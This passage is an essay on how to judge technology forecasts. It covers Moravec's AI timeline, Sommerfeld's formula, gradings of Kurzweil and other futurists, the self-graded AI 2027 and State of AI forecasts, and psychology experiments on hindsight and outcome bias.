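The times assume that the computers run at full speed, which real ones never reach in training. The GPT-3 figures come from Gwern. The cost of DeepSeek-V3 is the Chinese company DeepSeek's own figure for the final training run and leaves out the research before it. DeepSeek built its 2025 reasoning model R1 on V3. The figures for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, are estimates by Epoch AI. Other models probably cost more. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that companies were already training models that cost about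 $1 billion each.

Moravec's factory computer could therefore have trained GPT-3 easily and DeepSeek-V3 given more time. It would have needed more than a human lifetime to train Grok 4. He correctly expected training to take more computing power than running the trained model, but for the largest models he underestimated the difference by a factor of several hundred.

### Two errors in opposite directions

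Moravec underestimated how much AI would cost to develop, which would tend to make his date too early. He also thought that nobody would spend much on it, which would tend to make his date too late. We can check whether the two errors cancelled by correcting them one at a time.

Correcting only the spending moves the date to about 2008. Moravec wrote in 1998 that within a decade the biggest supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to match a brain, if anyone wanted to use one that way. By his own estimate of what AI required, a rich and determined buyer could have had the hardware in 2008, but not ChatGPT, because nobody knew how to build it.

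Correcting only the training cost moves the date the other way. If nobody had ever spent more than $1 million on training a model, DeepSeek-V3 would have had to become 5.6 times cheaper to train, and Grok 4 490 times cheaper. Since 2010, the price of computing on graphics cards has halved about every three and a half years. Astral Codex Ten quotes Open Philanthropy's estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Together these trends halve the cost of training about every year and a half. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would have arrived around 2028, and Grok 4 around 2038.

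So the errors partly cancelled, by between four and thirteen years. The real figure could be higher, because DeepSeek learned from models that other companies had spent far more to develop, and researchers with small budgets would have found better algorithms more slowly.

This was not all chance. Companies spent so much on computing power because it kept making their models better, as Moravec had said it would. If he was right that computing power drives progress, heavy spending on it was a natural consequence, but he argued against it instead of following his own theory to its conclusion.

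The timing of the spending was less predictable, because it depended on events that a forecaster in 1998 could not have known about. In October 2020, five months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, Gwern noted that no other organisation had produced a model even a tenth as large. Google's laboratories had the money and computers, but in his view they did not believe that scale alone would work. OpenAI did, and it had changed its legal structure so it could raise money from investors. If its leaders had been more cautious, the boom might have come several years later.

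Cotra's report estimated the cost of training, allowed for rising budgets and based its model on neural networks. According to the notes for the Astral Codex Ten Podcast episode *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the report "nailed the scaling hypothesis". Yet its median date of about 2050 now looks late to many forecasters. Cotra described the mechanism much better than Moravec did but may still end up further from the right date, so a grader who looks only at dates could rank the two in the wrong order.

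Yudkowsky's own expectations have not held up perfectly either. In 2021 he suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would plateau not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought something close to that design was a strong contender to reach transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Later systems that grew out of the same design have since discovered new mathematics. Those systems also had extra kinds of training, so they do not test Yudkowsky's exact claim, but Karnofsky's view has clearly held up better.

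### Sommerfeld's formula

Physics has a famous case of a right answer from a wrong theory. In 1916 the German physicist Arnold Sommerfeld explained why some of the lines in hydrogen's spectrum turn out, on close inspection, to be several lines very close together. He pictured the electron as a tiny planet that moves around the nucleus in an ellipse. Quantum rules allowed only certain ellipses. Relativity made the electron heavier as it sped up near the nucleus, so ellipses of different shapes had slightly different energies. To a close approximation, his formula is

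energy = −(13.6 ÷ n²) × [1 + (α² ÷ n) × (1 ÷ k − 3 ÷ (4n))] electronvolts.

Here n is the number of the energy level, k runs from 1 for the thinnest ellipse to n for a circle, and α is a constant equal to about 1/137. When n = 2, the two possible shapes differ in energy by 0.000045 electronvolts, about one part in 75,000 of the level's energy. The same year, Friedrich Paschen's measurements of helium atoms that had lost one electron agreed with Sommerfeld's theory.

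Electrons do not move in ellipses, and they have a property called spin, which nobody knew about in 1916. Physicists dropped Sommerfeld's picture in the 1920s. But in 1928 they worked out the energies of hydrogen from Paul Dirac's new equation, which took account of waves, spin and relativity, and got Sommerfeld's formula again, with a different meaning for k.

One explanation is that Sommerfeld's errors cancelled. He left out the electron's wave nature and its spin. Including the wave nature but not the spin makes the predicted gap in the second level 2.7 times too large, so correcting that error alone makes the prediction worse. The physicist Lawrence Biedenharn argued in 1983 that the agreement was no accident, because the same mathematical symmetry underlies both derivations.

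In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan used cases like this, though not Sommerfeld's, to argue that a theory's success is a poor sign of its truth. He was answering the many philosophers who held that a theory's success would be a miracle unless the theory were at least roughly true. Laudan listed many false theories that had made good predictions, including one that explained heat as a fluid called caloric and another that explained light as waves in an invisible ether.

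Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos argued that a successful prediction should earn credit only for the parts of a theory needed to derive it. Pierre-Simon Laplace, who believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, corrected Newton's figure for the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. His correction relied on air warming up when a sound wave compresses it too quickly for the heat to escape. This happens whether or not heat is a fluid, so his success supports the claim about compression but not the existence of caloric. Critics object that the necessary parts are easy to pick out once everyone knows which parts were true. Answering them requires checking which assumptions the original derivation needed.

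This works well for Moravec's hardware date. He calculated it from the retina, the size of the brain, the $1,000 price and the growth of computing power. The calculation would still give the 2020s without his ideas about robots, hand-written modules and perception coming before reasoning. His mistakes about the route do not discredit the date, just as Laplace's belief in caloric does not discredit his calculation of the speed of sound.

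Moravec dated the humanlike robot to 2040, a decade or more after the hardware, because he expected robots to develop in animal-like stages. The first two stages have already failed to appear on time. If a humanlike robot arrives in 2040 after skipping them, he will have been luckier about the robot than about the computer.

The comparison with Sommerfeld fails because his result is harder to attribute to luck than Moravec's. Sommerfeld's formula matched a whole pattern of lines to within a tiny fraction of their energy. Nobody gets that by guessing, so it needs a special explanation, such as Biedenharn's symmetry. Moravec got one date right to within a decade or so, which could be chance alone. If ten people guess independently and each has a 20% chance of coming that close, there is an 89% chance that at least one will.

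### Telling luck from insight

The old quantum theory worked well for hydrogen but failed on other problems, such as neutral helium, which has only one more electron. More cases would also help in judging Moravec's claim that computing power drives AI. If he is right, abilities should have followed computing power in many fields and over many years, and fields that got more of it should have advanced sooner.

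Chess fits this well. While most AI researchers worked on slow machines, computer companies lent chess programmers their best ones for the publicity. Moravec charted the results: chess programs rose from a rating of 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of moves they could examine grew ten-million-fold. He also mentioned satellite images and oil exploration as fields that had kept their access to big computers and done well. The chess evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment, though, because companies chose to sponsor chess and a game with fixed rules suits fast calculation unusually well.

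Moravec's figures for robot vision are a harder test. He wrote that 1 MIPS was enough to follow a white line, 100 MIPS to follow a road and 10,000 MIPS to find objects in clutter. AlexNet, which could sort photographs into a thousand categories, trained on hardware about 300 times as fast as the 10,000 MIPS figure. Its task was harder than finding parts in a bin, one of Moravec's examples, but the gap still suggests that he ranked the tasks correctly and set the requirements too low.

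Language offers the best evidence for the driver. Gwern gives a formula, fitted to OpenAI's experiments, for how badly a language model predicts text:

error = 2.57 × (computation used in training)^−0.048.

Every tenfold increase in computation cuts the error by about 10%, and this held across models of very different sizes. Similar things happened in other fields. The blog New Savanna quotes a computer vision researcher who spent months at Oxford designing elaborate networks before a simple system trained with far more computation beat them in early 2021. Because these results came from neural networks, they show that computing power drives progress once people have the right kind of program, but they don't show how long it takes to find one.

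Housework is the main evidence that Moravec's success with language was luck, because robots still cannot do it and a shortage of computing power does not explain why. Perhaps they lack only the training that language models have had. If robots improve steadily as companies train them with more computation and more recorded movement, Moravec will have been right that computing power drives progress in robotics, the field he knew best. If a company trains a robot on the scale of Grok 4 and it still cannot work in an unfamiliar kitchen, his success with language will look much more like luck.

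## What past attempts to grade technology forecasts found

We can't tell from one right date whether a forecaster was lucky, but a long list of dated forecasts might help. Ray Kurzweil made such a list in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, with forecasts for 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Several people have since graded his forecasts, and the share they judged right ranges from 7% to 86%. Much of that spread comes from differences in their grading rules, though they also did not all grade the same forecasts.

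### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009

Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book. He marked 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. "Essentially correct" meant that what he had predicted was only a few years away. He considered this fair because the book made its forecasts by decade. The first two groups together give the 86% success rate that his admirers often repeat.

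He reached that figure by interpreting his own forecasts generously. He counted his forecast that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as correct because people carried phones in their shirt pockets and wore iPods as pins. He defended a forecast that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by pointing to the sensors in cameras. When a critic marked his forecast of displays that project images onto the eye as false, he replied that he had never said they would be common. The wording leaves some room for each of these interpretations.

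For *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford University, split Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements and had other people grade them. Nine volunteers from the discussion sites LessWrong and Reddit took the statements in random order and marked each one true, weakly true, weakly false, false or impossible to decide. Armstrong gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011, but told graders not to give him the benefit of the doubt. He also told them to ask whether somebody in 1999 could have profited from believing the statement. But graders had to ignore triviality, so "Computers will get faster" would have counted as true.

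The nine volunteers gave 531 grades, of which 42% were true or weakly true and 46% were false or weakly false. One volunteer graded all 172 statements and so supplied almost a third of the grades, but the result barely changed when Armstrong weighted the graders equally.

A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, was much harsher. Only 30% of its grades were true or weakly true, and 57% were false or weakly false. These volunteers could choose which statements to grade, but together they covered all but one, so selection cannot explain the gap. They did not have Armstrong's instruction to judge each statement separately from its neighbours, so some may have marked a true statement false because the one next to it was false. Apart from that, the 12-point difference seems to come from the graders themselves.

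Kurzweil's higher figure is also partly due to how he counted. If three forecasts depend on a fourth and the fourth fails, Armstrong's graders would record four failures, while Kurzweil might count all four as one. Splitting a passage can also help the forecaster. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One grader marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks for the passage even though its only bold claim had failed.

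Before he recruited anyone, Armstrong graded ten passages himself, chosen at random from the 63 he found in the 2009 chapter. He judged five true to some extent, four false to some extent and one unclassifiable. A reader then graded the same ten and put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%. The two disagreed little about the state of technology, but they used different standards. Armstrong marked a passage weakly true if most of it held up, while the reader required every part to be basically right. The reader said that Kurzweil would have done better if each sentence had been graded separately.

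In one of the ten passages, Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would routinely do simple business by talking to a program, often one with an animated personality. Armstrong marked this weakly true because of Siri, Apple's voice assistant. The reader marked it false because Siri had no face and few people did business with it. Armstrong could count Siri, which went on sale in October 2011, only because of the two extra years.

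In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged Kurzweil's predictions surprisingly good but his own assessment of them very inaccurate.

### Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the book's chapter on 2019, which he split into 105 statements. Of 46 volunteers, 34 returned their grades, and 24 of those graded every statement. About 24% of the grades were "true" or "weakly true", and 52% were flatly "false", as Karnofsky noted in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*.

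The fall from 42% to 24% probably reflects the longer horizon, since Kurzweil was forecasting twenty years ahead instead of ten. But Armstrong also changed the grading rules. The 2009 forecasts had until 2011 to come true, while in his call for volunteers, *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, he told graders to judge the world as it was in 2019 and to ignore the effects of COVID-19.

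At least two grades depended on that instruction. Kurzweil had predicted that most meetings and most contact between teachers and students would take place remotely. Both forecasts were false in 2019, but the pandemic made them true for a while in 2020. With two years' leeway they might have counted as correct, although Kurzweil had expected better technology to cause the change. One volunteer objected that they would not deserve credit even then, because Kurzweil had been describing normal life rather than an emergency.

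Graders often disagreed about individual statements. On the five-point scale, from 1 for true to 5 for false, the standard deviation of a statement's grades averaged 0.97, or about one step. It would have been 2 if half the graders had chosen 1 and half had chosen 5. With 34 graders, a standard deviation of 0.97 makes a statement's average grade uncertain by about 0.17, so the panel's averages are fairly steady and much more reliable than a single grader's verdict.

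The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they called false. These were about realistic virtual presence, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and artificial touch that fully convinces the user. The graders disagreed most about whether computers were so widespread that a student lacking one was "rarely an issue". They could all see how common computers were, so they presumably disagreed about what "rarely" meant.

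A software engineer who reviewed these results in 2022 objected to pooling all the grades. Averaging the grades for each statement and rounding to the nearest step leaves only 3 of the 105 statements (3%) as true, whereas 12% of the individual grades were "true". But averaging also reduces the number of false results. Only 32 statements (30%) average 4.5 or worse, although about half the individual grades were "false". Averaging pulls contested statements towards the middle of the scale, so quoting only the drop in true results is misleading.

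The engineer also complained that graders had skipped statements. This matters little for the 2020 panel, which filled in 86% of the possible grades, because excluding the four people who had left gaps didn't change the result. The objection is stronger for the first panel, in 2013, whose members filled in only about a third of the possible grades.

### Computers, language and robots

Kurzweil's forecasts about computers were most accurate about price. In 2010 he extended his chart of the cost of computing to 2008 and found that the cost was still following the trend he had forecast. He was less accurate about how engineers would build the machines. His chapter on 2019 describes lattices of carbon nanotubes as a common type of circuit, but chipmakers still use silicon. He also wrote that electronic memory would have "fully replaced" spinning disks, a statement that divided the panel almost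 as much as the one about students.

Kurzweil was closer than Moravec on neural networks. He expected most computing in 2019 to go to neural networks and to genetic algorithms, which improve programs by trial and selection. A reader who revisited *Assessing Kurzweil* in 2020 thought that people in 1999 would have dismissed this forecast too, though only the neural network part had held up. The reader also thought Kurzweil was generally better on software than on hardware and biology.

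His language forecasts were mostly too early. He expected people in 2009 to create most of their text by dictation, which both Armstrong and the stricter reader called false. The reader who came back to the subject said that by 2020, accurate speech recognition, live captions and translation apps had arrived within the previous few years. A grader would therefore mark forecasts of similar abilities as wrong for 2009 and roughly right for 2019.

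Of Armstrong's ten passages, the one about intelligent roads comes closest to describing a robot. The stricter reader found no sign of these roads by 2012. Another reader expected that when cars did drive themselves, the intelligence would be in the car, and this has since happened. Driverless taxis carry passengers on ordinary roads in American cities, so Kurzweil expected self-driving cars too early and was wrong to put the intelligence in the road.

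The engineer's own grading of Kurzweil produced the lowest figure. The engineer graded Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's forecasts, which an admirer had cited in support of the 86%, and judged 4 of the 59 ratable ones true as written. The engineer thought the telephone translation apps that Kurzweil had cited in his defence worked too badly to count as a hit.

| Grader | Forecasts | What counted as a hit | Share of hits |
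|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Correct, or only a few years away | 86% |
| Armstrong alone | 10 passages for 2009 | Mostly right by 2011 | 50% |
| Reader of the same passages | The same 10 | Every part basically right | 10–20% |
| First 2013 panel | 172 statements for 2009 | True or weakly true by 2011 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | True or weakly true by 2011 | 30% |
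| 2020 panel | 105 statements for 2019 | True or weakly true in 2019 | 24% |
| Engineer | 59 from several books | True as written | 7% |

Many of Kurzweil's most clearly correct predictions had little to do with his theory of accelerating returns. The 2020 panel gave its best marks to his statements that an underclass would still exist and that privacy would remain a political issue despite strong encryption. The few predictions that the engineer passed included the continued spread of hearing implants and the absence of a giant economic collapse. Someone who had never heard of Kurzweil's theory could have predicted all of these, so they raise his score without supporting his account of what drives technology.

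### Futurists and science-fiction writers

The engineer also graded other people on a Wikipedia list of well-known futurists. Many had made forecasts too vague or too distant to score. Of those scored, the physicist Michio Kaku got 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10%. The engineer counted near misses as misses, but counted forecasts as hits even if they came true for a different reason than predicted. The engineer remarked that a strict reading would have failed many of these, because the futurists had written that one thing would result from another that never happened.

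For comparison, the engineer looked at a few people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 4.5 out of 9 for his 2004 forecasts about the software industry, or 7 to 8 out of 9 with credit for getting the direction right. The economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his settled bets. Caplan mostly bets against other people's rash claims, so his record is better evidence of skill at choosing bets than of an ability to foresee new technology. He also had some luck, since he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020 and Britain left on 31 January 2020.

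Karnofsky wanted a sample of people who were not famous for having been right, so he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade the forecasts in their non-fiction. Arb gathered 475 essays, interviews and books, about a third of that non-fiction, and hired contractors to score the forecasts. It offered readers $5 for each error they found. Karnofsky's main figures cover forecasts that looked at least 30 years ahead, and leave ambiguous cases and near misses out of the hit rate.

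| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without the ambiguous group | Hit rate if that group were all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

The contractors also rated each forecast's difficulty by how far it departed from what people believed at the time. On the difficult forecasts, Asimov was right 10 times out of 21 and Heinlein once out of 17, a much bigger gap than in their overall results. Asimov correctly wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, though people would be planning to go. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the surface.

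Asimov's best result is 83%, for difficult technology forecasts with a definite date. He had five hits and one miss, excluding four ambiguous cases. If those four were counted as misses, he would have scored 50%.

The Arb figures are weak evidence about timing, because most of the forecasts had no clear date. Arb usually gave an undated forecast the average horizon of the same writer's dated ones. Some of the hits were barely forecasts. The engineer found that Arb had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage containing only questions about computers in professional sport, and another about something that "may well" happen.

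Karnofsky concluded that the three writers had done about as well as you would expect of a thoughtful person. He had a stake in the answer because he was defending the value of long-range forecasts about AI, but he published his counts, so readers can draw their own conclusions.

He found a similar rate in an older study of *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. A panel judged that about 45% of the book's technology forecasts had come true. According to Open Philanthropy, the panelists differed greatly on the share, as Armstrong's graders later did. The panel gave high marks to the forecast of many uses for lasers, while the forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst failures.

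Karnofsky also cites overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% from two papers, though he had read only their abstracts. The 76% comes from Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti's assessment of long-range forecasts of military technology. Nobody can tell whether that is a better result than Asimov's 44% without knowing how hard the forecasts were.

### AI forecasters who grade themselves

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent. The group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), expresses each numerical result as a pace, where 1 means that events moved as fast as in the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast.

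Overall progress was 58–66% of the predicted pace, depending on how the group averaged across categories. If every prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The group preferred the lower figures, which made its own scenario look worse, for a sensible reason: it was less sure of what a given amount of computing power would achieve than of how much there would be.

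The individual results behind the average varied widely. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. For the length of coding task that AI could complete reliably, the group gives two grades. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of its forecasting model but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph it had published, which contained an error. Under Armstrong's rule that a forecast is what readers could have understood from it, the second grade is correct.

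The group found that most of the events it described were on schedule, though it admitted that several of its descriptions were already true when it published them. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was two months at most.

Grading a forecast on pace means assuming that events follow the predicted route and differ only in speed. The group projected the delay forward and, after allowing for slower growth in computing and staff, moved the rise to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November 2026 it had moved the start back to 2027. The pace measured over eight or nine months evidently did not predict the pace over the next eight or nine well.

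The annual *State of AI Report* has the longest record of short-range forecasts. Each edition includes up to about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) lists 69 graded forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% counting only full hits, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. Half credit makes the most difference for the 2025 batch, which had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, and raises its score from 20% to 45%.

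The rule can give half credit to a forecast that named the right trend but the wrong company, which is one kind of mistake about mechanism. A forecast loses more credit if the event happens later than predicted. In 2018 the editors predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China. They marked the forecast a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Kurzweil would probably have counted it as essentially correct, as he did with forecasts that were only a few years early.

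Another prediction graded as a miss may have been correct. In 2023 the editors predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year. They marked this wrong in 2024, although Dario Amodei said that year that such models were already in training. Outsiders seldom know what a company has spent, so a grader working to a deadline may mark a prediction wrong for lack of evidence that it came true.

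The editors' ten forecasts about products and company behaviour scored 75% with half credit, while their eight about hardware scored 44%. With so few forecasts, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, published a long list of dated forecasts on 1 January 2018, marking many of the dates "no earlier than" and others "by". He has graded himself every January since and promised to continue until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, Brooks (2020) explained that he colours a result green if he was right, red if he was too pessimistic and blue if he was too optimistic. His marks therefore record the direction of an error, which a hit rate leaves out.

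A forecast that something will happen no earlier than a given year comes true if nothing happens, so such forecasts easily score well. Brooks does not always take advantage of this. He wrote in 2018 that before 2025 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot that could carry a parcel from a van into a house. None had done so by January 2026, so the forecast was literally correct, but he counts the lack of progress as a sign that he was too optimistic (*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks 2026).

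Brooks predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and that researchers would already have published papers on it by 2018. He counts language models as that thing. ChatGPT caught the public's attention at the end of 2022, and *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the design behind it, appeared in June 2017. Brooks says he had no idea it would be language models and was lucky with the date.

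He deserves credit for the date but not for the mechanism, since he did not predict one. A stricter grader might deny him credit for the date too, because his full wording was the next big thing "beyond deep learning" (the method of training neural networks with many layers), and language models are a product of deep learning. The forecast came true only if "beyond" means "after the earlier successes of".

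Brooks is also the only one of these graders with a separate mark for a false mechanism. In 2025 he added the category "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened but depend on people whom the companies do not mention. He mainly applies it to driverless cars. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's taxis blocked junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. The company explained that its cars sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and that there had been too many requests at once. Brooks inferred that people had to look at the cameras and tell the cars what to do. A forecast of driverless taxis by 2025 would be right about the outcome, but Brooks would withhold full credit until the cars could manage without such help.

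### How the forecasts were chosen

None of these graders drew a random sample of technology forecasts. Armstrong picked Kurzweil because Kurzweil, unlike most forecasters, had written down many dated predictions. The engineer took most of the futurists from an existing list but chose the more accurate people from memory, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. Brooks and the editors of the *State of AI Report* volunteered to publish their own results, and people who expect to be embarrassed are less likely to volunteer. So the 40–50% hit rates that Karnofsky kept finding do not mean that a new AI forecast has a 40–50% chance of coming true.

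Different gradings of the same forecasts can be compared even if the forecasts aren't a random sample. Armstrong and his reader graded the same ten passages and reached hit rates of 50% and 10–20%, so the gap had to come from the rules and the two people applying them. The Youtopia volunteers provide similar evidence about graders. These results don't show how large the gap would be for other forecasts, but they are reason to doubt any single hit rate reported without its grading rule.

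The exercises also lack a good baseline for comparison. Armstrong wrote that even 30% accuracy was much better than chance, but when a reader asked how chance could be calculated, the reply was "Subjective impression". Readers suggested other baselines. One offered to look for a copy of Kurzweil's book in which they had noted, in high school, which forecasts seemed believable. Another, commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil*, proposed grading the 1998 forecasts of Joseph McMoneagle, who claimed to see the future psychically. His forecasts were specific enough to grade. For example, he predicted that the average computer in 2008 would have 128 megabytes of memory as standard.

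A third suggestion was to give some graders the opposite of each statement, so that "will be common" became "will not be common". If 42% of the grades supported Kurzweil's statements and 70% supported their opposites, the total would be 112%, and the extra 12 points would show that graders tended to agree with whichever statement they were given.

A forecast's difficulty is harder to correct for. Armstrong told his graders to ignore it because many forecasts look obvious once they have come true. Arb's contractors tried to rate it, but they had to guess how surprising a forecast from 1964 would have seemed to its first readers, and they already knew what had happened since.

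## What experiments show about hindsight bias in grading

Everyone who has graded Moravec's or Kurzweil's forecasts knew what had happened since they were written. Psychologists have studied for half a century how knowing the outcome changes people's judgement, usually by telling some people how a story ended and not telling others.

### Readers who knew the ending

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic 1975 experiment. Students in Israel read a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence stating how the war had ended, with a different ending for each group. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the account.

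| Ending | Estimate by students who did not know the ending | Estimate by students who believed this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other students and other events, including a near-riot in Atlanta. In all 24 comparisons, students who believed an ending had happened gave it a higher probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The effect occurred with both true and false endings.

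Some of that increase could be reasonable, since anyone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas. So Fischhoff asked another 80 students to answer as if they did not know the ending. Believing an ending still raised their estimates by 9.2 points. Another 94 students tried to guess how people who did not know the ending had answered, and their guesses rose by 8.7 points. A grader judging how surprising a forecast seemed in 1999 has much the same task.

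The ending also changed which facts readers thought important. According to the account, the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who did not know the ending rated the importance of this fact at 4.3 on a seven-point scale. Those who believed the British had won rated it 5.8, and those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1.

### Forecasters who misremember

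People also misremember their own forecasts. In Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), 116 students in Israel estimated the chances of various results of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, the students unexpectedly had to recall their estimates, or reconstruct any they had forgotten.

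About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% when the two sessions were two weeks apart and 84% when they were several months apart. For events they thought had not happened, only 57% tended to remember lower probabilities than they had given, which could easily be chance.

Such memories make the past look less surprising than it was. By the students' own account, 10% of the events they had originally called impossible took place, but very few of the events they remembered rating below 30% did.

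Moravec published his dates but gave no probabilities with them. A grader who asked him today how confident he had been in 1998 would probably get too high a figure for anything that has since come true.

### Good results and good reasoning

Knowing the result can distort a judgement even when the odds are known. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate a set of medical decisions. In one, a doctor chose to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but it killed 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 for an inexcusable decision to 3 for a clearly correct one, the students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died.

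The students knew the risk in both versions, so a mistaken memory of the odds cannot explain the gap. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was between 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment of this kind. Among people who said the outcome should not count, the gap was still 0.64 standard deviations.

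Hindsight bias and outcome bias can push Moravec's grade in opposite directions. Hindsight bias makes the arrival of capable AI in the 2020s look obvious, so he gets too little credit for having expected powerful, cheap computers then. Outcome bias makes his reasoning look better than it was because the date turned out right. On household robots, both biases lower his grade, because the failure now looks predictable and his reasoning looks worse than it did in 1998.

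Graders should still give results some weight. Baron and Hershey accept that a result is useful evidence when the judge knows less than the person who made the decision. Both can also learn from it about how the world works. A correct date makes it somewhat more likely that the forecaster's method was sound. The heart case is different because one death is no reason to revise a known risk of 8%.

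### The size of the bias

Two reviews have pooled the experiments on hindsight bias. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and called the effect small, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and rating it more probable. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found a difference of 0.39 standard deviations. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. A difference of 0.39 standard deviations means that the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't.

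An effect of that size would not change most grades. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham calculated that hindsight bias might change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task. Both reviews found larger effects for general-knowledge questions than for other material. Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects for real events and case histories, which are more like old forecasts.

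FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated studies, lists one successful repetition of the 1975 experiment and two failures. The successful one, from 2021, had 890 participants and found an effect size of 0.60. The same researchers also repeated a related 1977 experiment with 608 people and found an effect size of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*. The failures, from 2024 and 2025, are a reason to expect the bias to vary between groups of graders, but they do little to weaken the pooled results of about a hundred studies.

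*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) splits the bias into three beliefs, "I said it would happen", "it had to happen" and "I knew it would happen", which do not always appear together. In *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people's memories of their expectations shifted towards the outcome, yet they rated the outcome as less inevitable and less foreseeable than they had before it happened. So a grader might misremember what people expected in 1999 without thinking that chatbots were inevitable.

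### "Almost right" and "right, but early"

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting political forecasts from experts. In 1988 he asked specialists whether the Soviet Union would still exist in 1993. Across his questions, experts who were at least 80% sure were right only 45% of the time, according to *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*. Those who had been wrong often said they had been almost right, since the 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev could have saved communism. Experts who had been right very rarely admitted that they had been almost wrong for similar reasons.

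Another defence that Tetlock recorded is that the forecast was right but early. Moravec's admirers can say that the universal robot he predicted for 2010 is still coming, and that it would have come sooner if investors had funded robots instead of websites. Either claim may be true. But unless someone limits how late a prediction can come true, this defence can always keep it from being counted as wrong.

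A forecaster who was right about the date but wrong about the mechanism needs a different excuse, that the mechanism was only a detail. Moravec could say that he forecast cheap computing and that neural networks were just one way to use it. To be even-handed, he would also have to admit that the date was nearly wrong, since it depended partly on OpenAI's willingness to spend. Moravec's remark about luck came close to this admission, as did Rodney Brooks's remark about his own forecast of AI's next big thing. Such remarks are unusual, according to Tetlock's evidence.

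Success can also inflate a forecaster's opinion of their own skill. Roese and Vohs describe an experiment in which people watched a video about a couple, learned that one partner had had an affair, and guessed which. Those who then heard that they had guessed correctly thought they had paid closer attention to the video and rated themselves as better at understanding people in general.

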